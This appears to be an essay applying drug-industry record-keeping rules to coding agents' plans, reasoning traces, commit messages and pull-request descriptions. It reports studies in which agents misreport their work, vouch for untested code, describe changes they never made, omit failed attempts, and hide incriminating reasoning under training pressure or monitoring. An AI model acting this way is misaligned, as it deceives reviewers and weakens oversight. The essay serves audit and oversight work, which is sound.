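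Signatures can be hard to fit into the way a project works. In April 2026 a contributor named Blake proposed an optional "Acted-By" line for the kernel, with a signature over a fingerprint of the project's files. Kernel contributors send patches by email, and by the time a maintainer applies one, other changes have usually altered the files. The fingerprint then no longer matches, so the signature fails. Blake agreed that this would happen to most kernel submissions and withdrew the proposal.

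A valid signature shows only which key signed the commit. If an agent runs on a developer's computer with the developer's key loaded, its commits will carry the developer's valid signature, which makes the shared-login problem worse because the false attribution looks verified. Giving each agent account its own key would prevent this, and the team could revoke that key without locking out the developer. The signature would then show that the commit came from the agent's account, but the model version and session identifier would still be only as reliable as the software that recorded them.

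## Contemporaneous: reasons written before, during and after the change

Drug firms have to record work as it happens partly because people forget. A technician who reads 40 °C off a dial at nine may write 42 °C at noon. By noon the technician may also know whether the batch passed, and may round a doubtful reading towards the limit without meaning to deceive. An entry made at nine avoids this bias too, because the result does not exist yet.

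An agent can quote exactly what a command printed three hours earlier, as long as the text of the session is still in its context. Unlike people, who forget detail gradually, it loses a lot at once when the software around it shortens the session.

### What a model forgets

Agent software usually compacts a session when the context is 90 to 95% full. It asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the rest, and lets the model continue from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, warn that agents can silently lose the reasoning behind earlier decisions this way. Some setups remove the model's reasoning before it writes the summary.

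In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, including one to stay offline, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. The losses build up because the model writes each summary from the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

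Salle and colleagues also checked 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Instructions of the last two kinds are often the reason for a decision. Suppose the clinic had told its agent not to touch the database, so the agent corrected the times when displaying them. If a summary drops that instruction, the agent can't give the true reason in its commit message, and may well give another that fits the code.

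The agent is also unlikely to notice the gap. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent cannot detect errors in a summary from the shortened context alone. A fluent summary gives the model no warning comparable to the doubt a technician may feel about a hazy memory.

The software can keep the full session even if the model no longer sees it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes a design that marks where a summary takes over but never alters the underlying log, so someone can replay the session later. But if a developer opens a new session and asks why the agent made the change, the model can only read the code and its history unless someone gives it the log.

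Models are probably also prone to fitting their account of a change to its outcome, even without a motive. An agent that writes its message after the tests pass has the finished code and the passing tests in its context, so it can easily produce a tidy story that leads up to them.

### Before the edit: the plan

An agent can't fit a plan to an outcome it hasn't seen, but a plan records only what the agent intends, and agents often depart from their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported bugs. In the standard setting, the tool told each agent to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and then validate the patch, but nothing enforced these stages. One model usually skipped reproducing the bug, and another often left out stages or took them in a different order. Repeating the plan every five steps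 reduced the violations.

Those agents were following someone else's plan, so the runs show little about how well agents keep to their own. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps in plans they wrote themselves. Human users were no more likely to intervene when this happened. Departing from a plan is often sensible, as it was for the clinic's agent, but a reader who relies on the plan to explain the finished code will be misled.

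A plan that nobody updates resembles the maintenance forms that the FDA found at Tentamus, which were signed and dated before anyone had filled them in. An agent can write its plan early, but filing that plan as an account of what happened is a mistake. The agent can avoid this by leaving the old plan readable and adding a dated line with the new choice and the reason for it, as an analyst would correct a worksheet.

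### During the work: notes

The best time for the agent to record why it dropped the single time zone is when it makes the change. At that point, it has the error message in its context and doesn't yet know whether the new approach will work. Writing a note also takes an agent little effort, whereas a lab analyst may have to stop and take off gloves. The software could even block each edit until the agent explains it in a sentence.

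Requiring a model to write its reasons before a change could alter its decisions, whereas recording a thermometer reading does not alter the temperature. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The models had to reason before deciding in some runs, and decide before explaining in others. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

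The explanations differed too. Reasons written before the decision were a fairly even mix of appeals to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and appeals to rules, such as protecting the vulnerable, while reasons written afterwards leaned towards outcomes. The earlier reasons also correlated much more strongly with how often a model saved the larger group, so they were a better guide to its choices. This supports recording reasons early, but the two sets of answers came from separate runs, so no model explained the same choice both before and after making it. Trolley problems are also very different from software changes.

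### At the end of the run: the report

People who write an account late tend to adjust it to fit the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that agents' reports followed what they did when they kept to their plans, but when they departed from a plan, the reported order of events was closer to the planned order than to the real one. The study did not establish whether this comes from training on coherent narratives or from using the plan as an outline for the summary. It also did not show that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

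Whether a reason is valid can still depend on the order of events. "I kept this version because the tests passed" is a valid reason only if the tests ran on that version. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' final reports against the recorded runs. In four of one set of six unsupported reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

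*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. Comparing the two times would have revealed the error. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims Yang and colleagues classified, 13 misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. Another 12 credited work or results to the wrong version of something, as in this case. Most of the rest overstated success.

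Agents seem to do better on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software a small project and a one-line instruction, with a tempting shortcut available. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. This may be because a short run gives an agent less to lose track of, but the study did not test that explanation.

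Training may also improve late accounts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of cases in stress tests. So a late account can be fairly reliable on a narrow question such as "did you break a rule?" An account of why the model chose one design over another is harder to check, because there may be no rule to compare it with.

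There are only a few of these experiments, and most test what agents did rather than why. None of the studies used the more direct test of asking an agent for its reason when it makes a choice, asking again after the run, and comparing both answers with the log.

### Afterwards: messages written from the diff alone

Many tools write commit messages without access to the session. Some use a model trained on past diffs and the messages people wrote for them, or find a similar old diff and use its message as a guide. Others give the diff to a large language model and ask for a message. In each case the tool predicts what someone would have written about the change.

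The tool in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) explains separately what changed and why. It summarises the "what" directly, since the diff shows which lines changed. The paper notes that the diff does not fully reveal the intent behind a change, so the tool infers the most plausible intent and later refines it by matching the change to reports in the project's issue tracker.

The clinic's diff would show new code that corrects times just before the screen displays them. The agent might have put it there to keep the fix small, to avoid breaking an older part of the program, or because someone had told it to leave the database alone. The diff fits all three reasons equally well, so even if the tool picks the right one, a reader can't tell that from the message.

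When a commit message doesn't give the reason for a change, the reason is often recorded elsewhere in the project. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched the records around 63 changes to five Java projects, made before 2022. The commit message explained why the change was needed in 10 cases, and only other records did so in 24. The researchers found no explanation for the remaining 29. In one case, the commit message announced that the project was dropping support for a networking feature. The reason was a fault in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, which developers had discussed in the issue tracker. None of the commit messages mentioned the alternatives that developers had considered.

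Giving a tool more than the diff therefore helps. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) found that adding the related issue helps a model capture the reason for a change. Sun and colleagues built a tool that searches all the records around a commit for sentences about reasons and summarises those sentences. It found 93% of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it picked were relevant. Its summaries are still reconstructions, but they draw on what people wrote while discussing the change.

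Common ways of scoring messages can hide this weakness. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that agents' commit messages match their diffs better than people's do, with median scores of 0.72 and 0.68. Each score measures how similar the real message is to one a model wrote from the diff. A developer who mentions a customer's complaint would probably lose points, because the complaint isn't in the diff.

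Teams can still use messages written from diffs if they label them, as a laboratory labels a late entry. A label could read "Reason inferred from the diff on 5 December, with no access to the session", followed by the model's name. The date alone is not enough, because readers would still assume that the message's author knew the reason.

### Proving when someone wrote a reason

Git stores two dates with each commit. The author date is meant to show when someone first made the change, and the committer date when someone last recorded it in its present form. Both normally come from the clock of the computer in use, and a user can set either to any value with a short command. The dates can also differ without any tampering. When a developer moves a commit on top of newer changes, Git normally keeps the old author date and sets a new committer date. An auditor should treat both dates as unverified.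 The time a hosting service received the commit is better evidence, because it comes from the service's own clock.

Git offers stronger evidence of order. It identifies each commit by a hash, a short string computed by a fixed formula from the commit's contents, so changing a single letter produces a different hash. Each commit also contains the hash of the one before it, which nobody could have included before that earlier commit existed. If a plan is in one commit and the code is in the next, the code's commit must have come second.

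But this proves only the order of the commits. A developer could finish the code without committing it, commit a plan that matches it, and then commit the code. They could also rebuild the whole chain later with any dates they like, and other people would notice only if they had kept the old hashes.

A trusted timestamp ties a hash to a time on someone else's clock. The usual method follows RFC 3161, an internet standard published in 2001:

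1. The user computes the hash of a document and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result, called a token.
3. Later, a checker computes the document's hash again, compares it with the one in the token and verifies the authority's signature.

The timestamping authority never sees the document. Its token shows that the document existed by the stated time, but the author may have written it much earlier. Anyone checking the token also has to trust the authority to keep its clock accurate and its signing key safe.

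An append-only public log reduces this dependence on one organisation. Such logs already exist for website certificates and software signatures. The operator combines the hashes of all entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes this hash regularly. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying about 20 other hashes. Anyone who kept last week's overall hash can check that this week's log only adds entries to the end of last week's, so the operator can't insert a record into last week's log without being detected. The entry's exact time still comes from the operator or a timestamping authority.

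### Sealing a reason before the edit

A team could use these tools to show that the clinic's agent stated its reason before it changed the code.

At 10:02 the agent writes down its plan for a single standard time zone and the reason for it. The software around the agent adds the hash of the latest commit, which shows that the plan was sealed after that commit. It also adds a random number, so that an outsider who sees the note's hash can't recover a short plan by guessing likely wordings until one matches. The software then hashes the whole note, sends the hash for a timestamp, and lets the agent edit files only once the timestamp token arrives.

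At 10:31 the agent finds that the plan breaks an older part of the program. Before it edits anything else, it writes a second note with the new choice and the reason. The software adds the first note's hash to the second note and seals it in the same way. At 10:50 the agent commits the code with both hashes in the commit message. The team keeps the notes, the random numbers and the tokens, since a hash can't be checked without the text it came from.

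A reviewer can then recompute the hashes, check the tokens, and search the session log for any edit made before the note that should explain it. The tokens don't record when the agent changed the code, so that evidence has to come from the software that held back the edits.

Someone could cheat in two ways even if every timestamp is correct. They could seal ten plans and later show only the one that matches the result. Numbering the notes in a shared log would expose the missing nine, much as a quality unit finds a missing worksheet by counting its blank forms. They could also let an agent finish the task, then start a new session with the solution in its instructions and have it "plan" the same change. This rehearsal is much easier with an agent than with a laboratory analyst, who would have to repeat the physical work. To catch it, the team needs a record of every run, including discarded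 ones.

Sealing a reason also doesn't make it true. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model settles on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. An agent that had already settled on correcting the times at display could write a sensible argument for that choice, and the software could seal it seconds later, before any edit. The timestamp would be right even if the argument had played no part in the choice.

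## Original and complete: which version of the reasoning has to be kept

A sealed note can prove when an agent wrote down a reason, but the agent may also have given reasons in several other places, and these may conflict. Laboratories face the same problem when an analyst's scribbled weight, notebook entry and typed report differ. The FDA expects a firm to keep the first version and every result leading to the final one.

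### The FDA's rules on notes, reprocessing and repeat tests

The rule against throwing away loose notes after copying them matters because nobody could otherwise tell an honest copy from an altered one. If the note had 9.4 mg and the notebook has 9.8 mg, the change can be detected only by checking the note. The FDA applies the same reasoning to software. It expects chromatography systems to save each injection as it finishes, not at the end of a set, and to log any aborted injection, which the firm should then investigate and justify. Otherwise an analyst could see a bad result forming, stop the run and leave no record of it.

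The firm must keep every reprocessed result, because a reviewer who sees only the last one can't tell whether the analyst adjusted it once for a good reason or repeatedly until it gave the desired result. The firm must also follow a written procedure for reprocessing, which the FDA says most analyses shouldn't regularly need.

The FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", repeating a test until it gives the result the firm wants. Suppose a bad batch has a 5% chance of passing each test through random error. If the laboratory runs ten independent tests and reports the best one, the chance of a pass rises to about 40%. The printout of that pass would be genuine, and an inspector who didn't know about the other nine tests would find nothing wrong with it. This is why even obvious errors have to stay in the records.

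### Which of an agent's texts is the original

Which version of the reasoning has to be kept depends on what the reader wants to know, because the same text can be the original record of one fact and a transcription of another.

| Text | Nearest laboratory counterpart | What it is the original record of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | None | Reasons the model wrote out before acting |
| Tool calls and their results | Instrument data and audit trail | What the agent did and what came back |
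| Working notes | Notebook entries | Plans and reasons the agent noted as it went |
| Summary at the end of the session | Typed report | Usually nothing, since it retells the session |
| Pull request description | Certificate sent to a customer | Usually nothing, since it retells the summary |

The sentence "All 212 tests pass" in a pull request description is a transcription of the test runner's output in the session log, which is the original. Some tools shorten long output before the model reads it. In that case, the log should hold both the full and shortened versions.

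The original record of a reason is harder to identify, because it is wherever the agent first wrote the reason down. Suppose the clinic's agent wrote in its trace at 10:31 that an older part of the program expects local times, so it would convert the times at display. That entry is the first capture, and a commit message giving the same reason is a copy of it. If the reason first appears in the commit message, the message is the original record, but it was made late. A reviewer can often find out which it is by searching the full trace for an earlier mention. In a shortened trace, the reason may be missing because the agent never wrote it or because somebody cut it.

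### What the main providers show

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* now all describe services that don't give ordinary customers the raw reasoning. The companies hide it to protect their intellectual property and limit leaks.

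| Provider and date of documentation | Summary of the reasoning | Encrypted full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | On request; newer models omit it by default | Comes with each block of reasoning |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | On request | On request |
| Google, September 2026 | On request; sometimes empty | Always comes with the reasoning step |

A team that installs a coding agent and keeps the default settings may have no readable record of its reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Claude Code saves to disk and finding a 600-character encrypted string in place of the reasoning. Anthropic holds the key, and McCanna adds that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

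The summary can also vary with the product. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gave the same model the same coin-weighing puzzle by two routes and asked for a detailed summary both times. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the paid programming interface returned whole paragraphs. This was one user's test, but it suggests that a thin summary may reflect the product more than the reasoning.

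The model itself may also lose access to its reasoning. OpenAI describes conversations in which its service keeps the visible text of each turn and discards the reasoning. If a developer in such a conversation asks for a commit message after the work is finished, the model writes it without the reasoning that led to the change. Anthropic's newer models keep their reasoning from earlier turns, but other models often can't read it. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning that either of them produced. If a team does the work with Fable 5.2 and switches to a cheaper model for the message, the cheaper model has to infer the reasons from the rest of the session.

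Teams can keep the full reasoning by running a model whose weights are public. Armin Ronacher points out that one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, writes its reasoning as plain text before its answer, so whoever runs the model can save every word.

### Why a summary is not a true copy

A provider's summary of the reasoning deliberately leaves out information, so it is not a true copy. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary. Anthropic states that summarising preserves the key ideas, which may well be right, but customers cannot check this.

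*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) gives an idea of what checking would involve. It scored summaries of a model's reasoning by using fixed rules to pick out items from the original and from the summary. One measure was the share of the original's items that survived, so a summary that kept 30 of 40 items would score 75%. Another counted items in the summary that were absent from the original or contradicted it. Neither measure works without the original. A reviewer who has only the summary can judge whether it makes sense, but a summary that leaves out the agent's main worry might make just as much sense.

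Outsiders can at least compare the length of a summary with that of the full reasoning, because providers charge for the full reasoning and report its size in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In the forum user's test, the paid interface reported 2,588 reasoning tokens for the coin puzzle. If a similar count comes with a two-line summary, the summary leaves out a great deal, though the reviewer can't know whether any of it mattered.

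The encrypted version is the stronger candidate for the original. Anthropic's service checks that Claude produced each block it gets back, and with recent models it may reject a request if somebody has changed an earlier message in the conversation. Few paper notebooks are as well protected against tampering. But the team can't read what it is storing, so the record is not "available" in the ALCOA+ sense. Blocks from several recent models also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. The team can't rely on the model to repeat its reasoning either, since Anthropic warns that some models may refuse.

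Providers could fix much of this without publishing any reasoning by letting an independent auditor decrypt a random sample of traces and score the summaries against them. A laboratory can similarly validate a copying process instead of checking every copy. Until then, teams that store a summary should label it "provider's summary of hidden reasoning" so nobody later mistakes it for the trace.

### Failed attempts

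Suppose a test books an appointment on the night the clocks change, and the clinic's agent tries nine fixes that fail it. The tenth passes, and the agent's pull request description reads "Corrects the offset at display. All tests pass." Both sentences are true, but they leave out that attempts four to nine changed only the date on which the program expects the clocks to change, and that the tenth happened to use the date in the test. The program will be an hour out again next year. A reviewer would probably notice this quickly with all ten attempts side by side, but might miss it after seeing only the tenth.

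The rule against testing into compliance applies to some of this behaviour. Rerunning unchanged code until an unreliable test passes is the same fault as retesting a bad batch until it passes. Changing the code between runs is acceptable, ordinary debugging. It is closer to reprocessing, which analysts may do as long as they keep each version. But if an agent has used one test to choose among ten versions, passing that test is weaker evidence that the chosen version works. The reviewer needs to know about the other nine versions in order to ask for a new test.

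There is less evidence on omissions than on false statements. The studies of agents' final reports in the previous section mostly counted false or unsupported claims, and a report can leave out nine failures without making either kind of claim. The older commit messages that Sun and colleagues studied also left out rejected options, and an agent that learned from such messages will presumably do the same.

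Failed attempts can also disappear when the software summarises a long session. Some summarising prompts are written to prevent this. *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on teaching models to manage their own context, uses a prompt that asks for a summary about a tenth as long as the reasoning but requires it to keep "important rejected attempts". That is sensible for helping a model finish its task, but it lets the summariser decide which failures matter. Analysts aren't allowed that choice, because someone who wants a batch to pass can find reasons why each bad result was unimportant.

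In the pull request description, one line for each abandoned approach, with the reason for dropping it and a link to the log, would be enough for most reviewers. The software that ran the tests should supply the number of attempts, since a count from the agent would be another transcription.

### The case against keeping every word

GMP has never required analysts to write down their thoughts. A reasoning trace is full of guesses that the model soon abandoned, and reading it as a statement of reasons may be unfair, like holding a chemist to a passing remark at the bench. On this view, a team should keep the log of actions and a deliberate justification, and discard the trace.

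I think the FDA's rule on loose paper is a better guide to what teams should have to create than to what they may throw away. The rule covers required data and not musings, but the agency routinely asks for documents that nobody made as GMP records, such as shipping papers, if they help reconstruct what happened. It also treats an email authorising the release of a batch as a record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, although whether a trace gives the true reason is a separate question. So if a reviewer relies on the stated reason when approving a change, the team should keep the trace in which the reason first appeared. If the reviewer relies only on the code and fresh tests, losing the trace matters much less.

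Privacy is a more practical objection. A session log includes whatever the agent read, which at the clinic could mean passwords and patients' names. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials from encrypted reasoning in logs that developers had published (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). Some of the developers had tried to remove private details first, but they couldn't read the encrypted text to clean it. A team should therefore keep encrypted reasoning as confidential as the most sensitive file the agent opened.

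### Training pressure on traces

If a manager punishes crossings-out, staff will keep clean notebooks, probably by drafting on scrap paper and throwing it away. Developers could cause a similar problem by rewarding a model for reasoning traces that look good. When Anthropic first displayed Claude's reasoning, it speculated that models might think differently if they learned in training that their thoughts would be displayed. OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising a model for incriminating thoughts can teach it to omit them while still misbehaving. Its policy since then has been not to grade traces directly.

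Both companies have since done it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed reasoning traces (also called "chain of thought", or CoT) to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had previously made a separate mistake of the same kind.

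OpenAI found that automated graders had seen reasoning traces during the training of several of its released models. Its investigation found no clear harm, because the graders gave similar scores with and without the traces, and a general measure of how revealing the traces were stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The rest comes from effects too rare for either check to detect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of training runs. If 0.1% of those runs had mentioned a goal the model shouldn't have, and the grader had penalized only those, that would be 15 of every million training runs. Training is so extensive that even that few might teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the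 training suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

Avoiding accidental grading may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's final answers can also change how it writes its traces, and suspects that this has had more effect than the accidental grading.

Traces have also become less revealing for reasons that are hard to identify. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could control its trace better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the company's finding that telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its trace disproportionately. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra also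 writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintended.

None of this is a reason to throw traces away. A software team can read every trace its agents leave without affecting the model, as long as the team's judgements don't feed back into training. Scoring traces is the danger, so a team that finds a bad one should correct the work or the agent's instructions rather than rate the trace. The Astra result also suggests that a standing instruction such as "auditors will read your reasoning" could lead agents to write down less of their reasoning.

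### Storing sessions with commits

Coding agents commonly save each session as a text file with one line for each message, command and result. The team has to link that file to the commit the session produced.

Git notes attach text to a commit without changing the commit's hash, so a note can hold a log that was still growing when the agent committed the code. But Git doesn't share notes between computers by default, and if a developer rewrites a commit, its note normally stays with the old version. A team can instead put logs on a separate branch of the same repository. The logs will then travel with the code, but so will any private data in them, and everyone who copies the full history has to download them.

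Most teams are probably better off keeping the log in a restricted archive and putting only its hash in the commit message. The hash will expose any later change to the log, and if the log goes missing, the hash still shows that it existed.

Privacy complicates this, because deleting one password from the log changes the hash of the whole file. The software can avoid this by hashing each entry with its own random number, then hashing the list of results. If the clinic has to remove a patient's name, it deletes that entry and its random number but leaves the entry's hash in the list. A reviewer can still verify everything else and see where the gap is. The team should record who removed the entry and why.

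Storage is cheap. If a team runs 200 sessions a day and each log takes up 5 megabytes, it will have about 365 gigabytes after a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud services charge, that comes to about $7 a month. Controlling access, handling deletion requests and finding the right entry years later will cost far more.

Section 211.180 of the US drug manufacturing rules requires firms to keep a batch record for at least a year after the batch expires. Code has no expiry date, so the closest equivalent is to keep the log for as long as the code is in use and for some time after. A team that can't afford to keep everything that long should delete the traces first, because it can check the tool calls and results against the code.

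## Accurate about the change: whether the description matches what was done

Suppose the clinic's agent finishes with the message "Corrects the offset at display to keep the fix small. All 212 tests pass." A reviewer can check most of this against the diff and the session log, but can't tell from either whether "to keep the fix small" was the agent's real reason.

The accuracy of the checkable part of a rationale affects how far a reviewer should believe the rest. If an agent misreports which files it changed, reviewers have little reason to trust its explanation of why it changed them, just as one false entry makes an inspector doubt a laboratory's other records.

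### A score for 23,247 descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 pull request descriptions with the changes they described. Five coding agents had written them for public projects, and the projects had since merged or closed every request. The researchers gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

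score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. File type measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type measures whether the wording fits the request's label in the dataset, such as "bug fix" or "feature". File type has the most weight because it is the easiest to verify. The researchers flagged every description that scored below 0.61, the threshold that best balanced false alarms against misses on a sample they labelled by hand.

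Suppose the clinic's agent writes "Corrects the offset at display and adds tests for both clock changes", but the diff has 15 new lines in one display file and no tests. The short description suits the small change, so suppose scope scores 1. "Corrects" suits a bug fix, so task type also scores 1. File type scores 0 because the description mentions tests and the diff has none. The total is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.60, just under the threshold, so the method flags the description. If file type scored 0.5 because the agent did change the display code, the total would be 0.80 and the false description would pass.

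The score also doesn't detect false statements about how the code behaves. A description could still score 1 if the agent wrote that its fix works all year when it works only in spring.

The method flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, and the rate varied about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Flagged | Share flagged | Accepted when flagged | Accepted when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
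| Cursor | 31 of 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Two annotators classified the errors in 432 descriptions that were wrong or partly wrong. In 45.4%, the agent described changes it had never made, much as the operators at Apollo recorded a processing step while the equipment was off. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. The score had flagged most of the 432 descriptions, so these percentages partly reflect which errors it is good at finding.

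### How many descriptions were really wrong

In the hand-labelled sample, the score's precision was 0.742, so about three quarters of the flagged descriptions were misaligned with the code. Its recall was 0.548, so only a little over half of the misaligned descriptions were flagged. If both rates hold for the whole collection, about 301 of the 406 flags are correct (406 × 0.742), and about 550 descriptions are misaligned (301 ÷ 0.548), or 2.4%.

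This estimate is rough because the 600 labelled requests weren't a random sample. The researchers spread them across agents, task types and score ranges, which overrepresented low scores. The published rates work out to 42 misaligned descriptions in the sample. The score flagged 23 of them, missed 19 and wrongly flagged 8 others. That makes 31 flagged requests out of 600, or about 5%, three times the rate in the full collection. High-scoring descriptions were underrepresented, and so were the misaligned ones among them.

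Estimating from the misses gives a higher figure. Of the 569 descriptions the score didn't flag, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. The same share of the 22,841 unflagged descriptions in the collection would be about 760, for a total of about 1,060. That is probably too high, because the sample likely also had too many borderline scores, where mismatches should be more common. The true number is probably between 550 and 1,060, but 19 misses are too few to narrow it down. These figures all exclude descriptions that were only partly wrong, which the researchers counted as aligned for this purpose.

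### What Copilot does to the averages

Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged descriptions, and projects accepted only eight of those 234 requests. Some flagged descriptions were placeholders for unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" ("work in progress") or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a request before writing the code and then stops, it leaves a description of work that was never done, like a maintenance form signed in advance.

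The gap in acceptance between flagged pull requests and the rest (28.3% against 80.0%) is weak evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions, because nobody merges an empty request, whatever its description says. Excluding Copilot's requests, projects accepted 107 of the 172 flagged requests, or 62%, against about 82% of the rest, which shrinks the gap from 52 points to 20. Flagged requests still fared worse after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But an agent that describes its work badly may also have done it badly, and the adjustment can't separate the effect of a bad description from that of bad work.

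Flagged requests that projects merged took longer to merge than unflagged ones, averaging 55.8 hours against 16.0. Copilot's requests merged faster when flagged, but there were only eight of these.

The data are also old. Pham and Ghaleb, who used the same collection, date its agent requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out 16 months after the last of those requests. The ranking of agents in the table is therefore weak evidence of which one writes the most accurate descriptions today.

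### Why other studies found close agreement

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that agents' descriptions match their diffs about as well as people's do, and slightly better on some measures. Pham and Ghaleb also found generally close agreement. Yang and colleagues, whose classification of false claims came up earlier, found errors in more than a third of the reports they sampled. These results are compatible, because the researchers compared different things:

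| Study | Text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Descriptions of merged and rejected requests | Size, file types and task label of the change | 1.7% flagged |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Descriptions of merged requests | Wording and meaning of the diff | Median similarity 0.94 for agents, 0.93 for people |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Descriptions of requests | The same request's commit messages | Median similarity 0.86 for agents, 0.88 for people |
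| Yang and colleagues | Agents' reports on their work | Session records, claim by claim | 37% had at least one false or unsupported claim |

The high similarity scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. Ogenrwot and Businge used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. With the model behind the figures in the table, the lowest score among 24,014 agent requests was 0.72. A description that promises tests for the clock change would probably score well even if the diff contained no tests, because the code that corrects for the clock change is about the same subject. Gong and colleagues tried using an embedding from another model to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all requests, and only about 8% of its flags were correct on the labelled sample.

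Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged requests. The same filter would have removed 291 of the 406 descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged, including nearly all of Copilot's.

Yang and colleagues applied a much stricter test, in which one bad claim counts against the whole report. The reports they checked made about six checkable claims each. If an agent got each claim wrong 5% of the time, independently, about a quarter of six-claim reports would contain an error. The agents actually got roughly one claim in five wrong, but the errors clustered. Of the 435 reports, 57 had three or more errors and 273 had none. The sample came from developers who chose to log their sessions publicly, mostly with Claude models from early 2026, and may not represent other users.

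Perhaps 2 to 5% of the older agents' descriptions were plainly about something other than the change, but a reviewer who relies on every sentence of a report will probably be misled far more often than that.

### Consistent: when an agent's accounts agree

An agent describes the same work in its plan, commit messages, pull request description and final report. "Consistent" should therefore mean that these accounts agree, as well as follow a uniform order and format. A reviewer can compare them without running any code. If the pull request description mentions tests but no commit message does, the reviewer should look for the tests.

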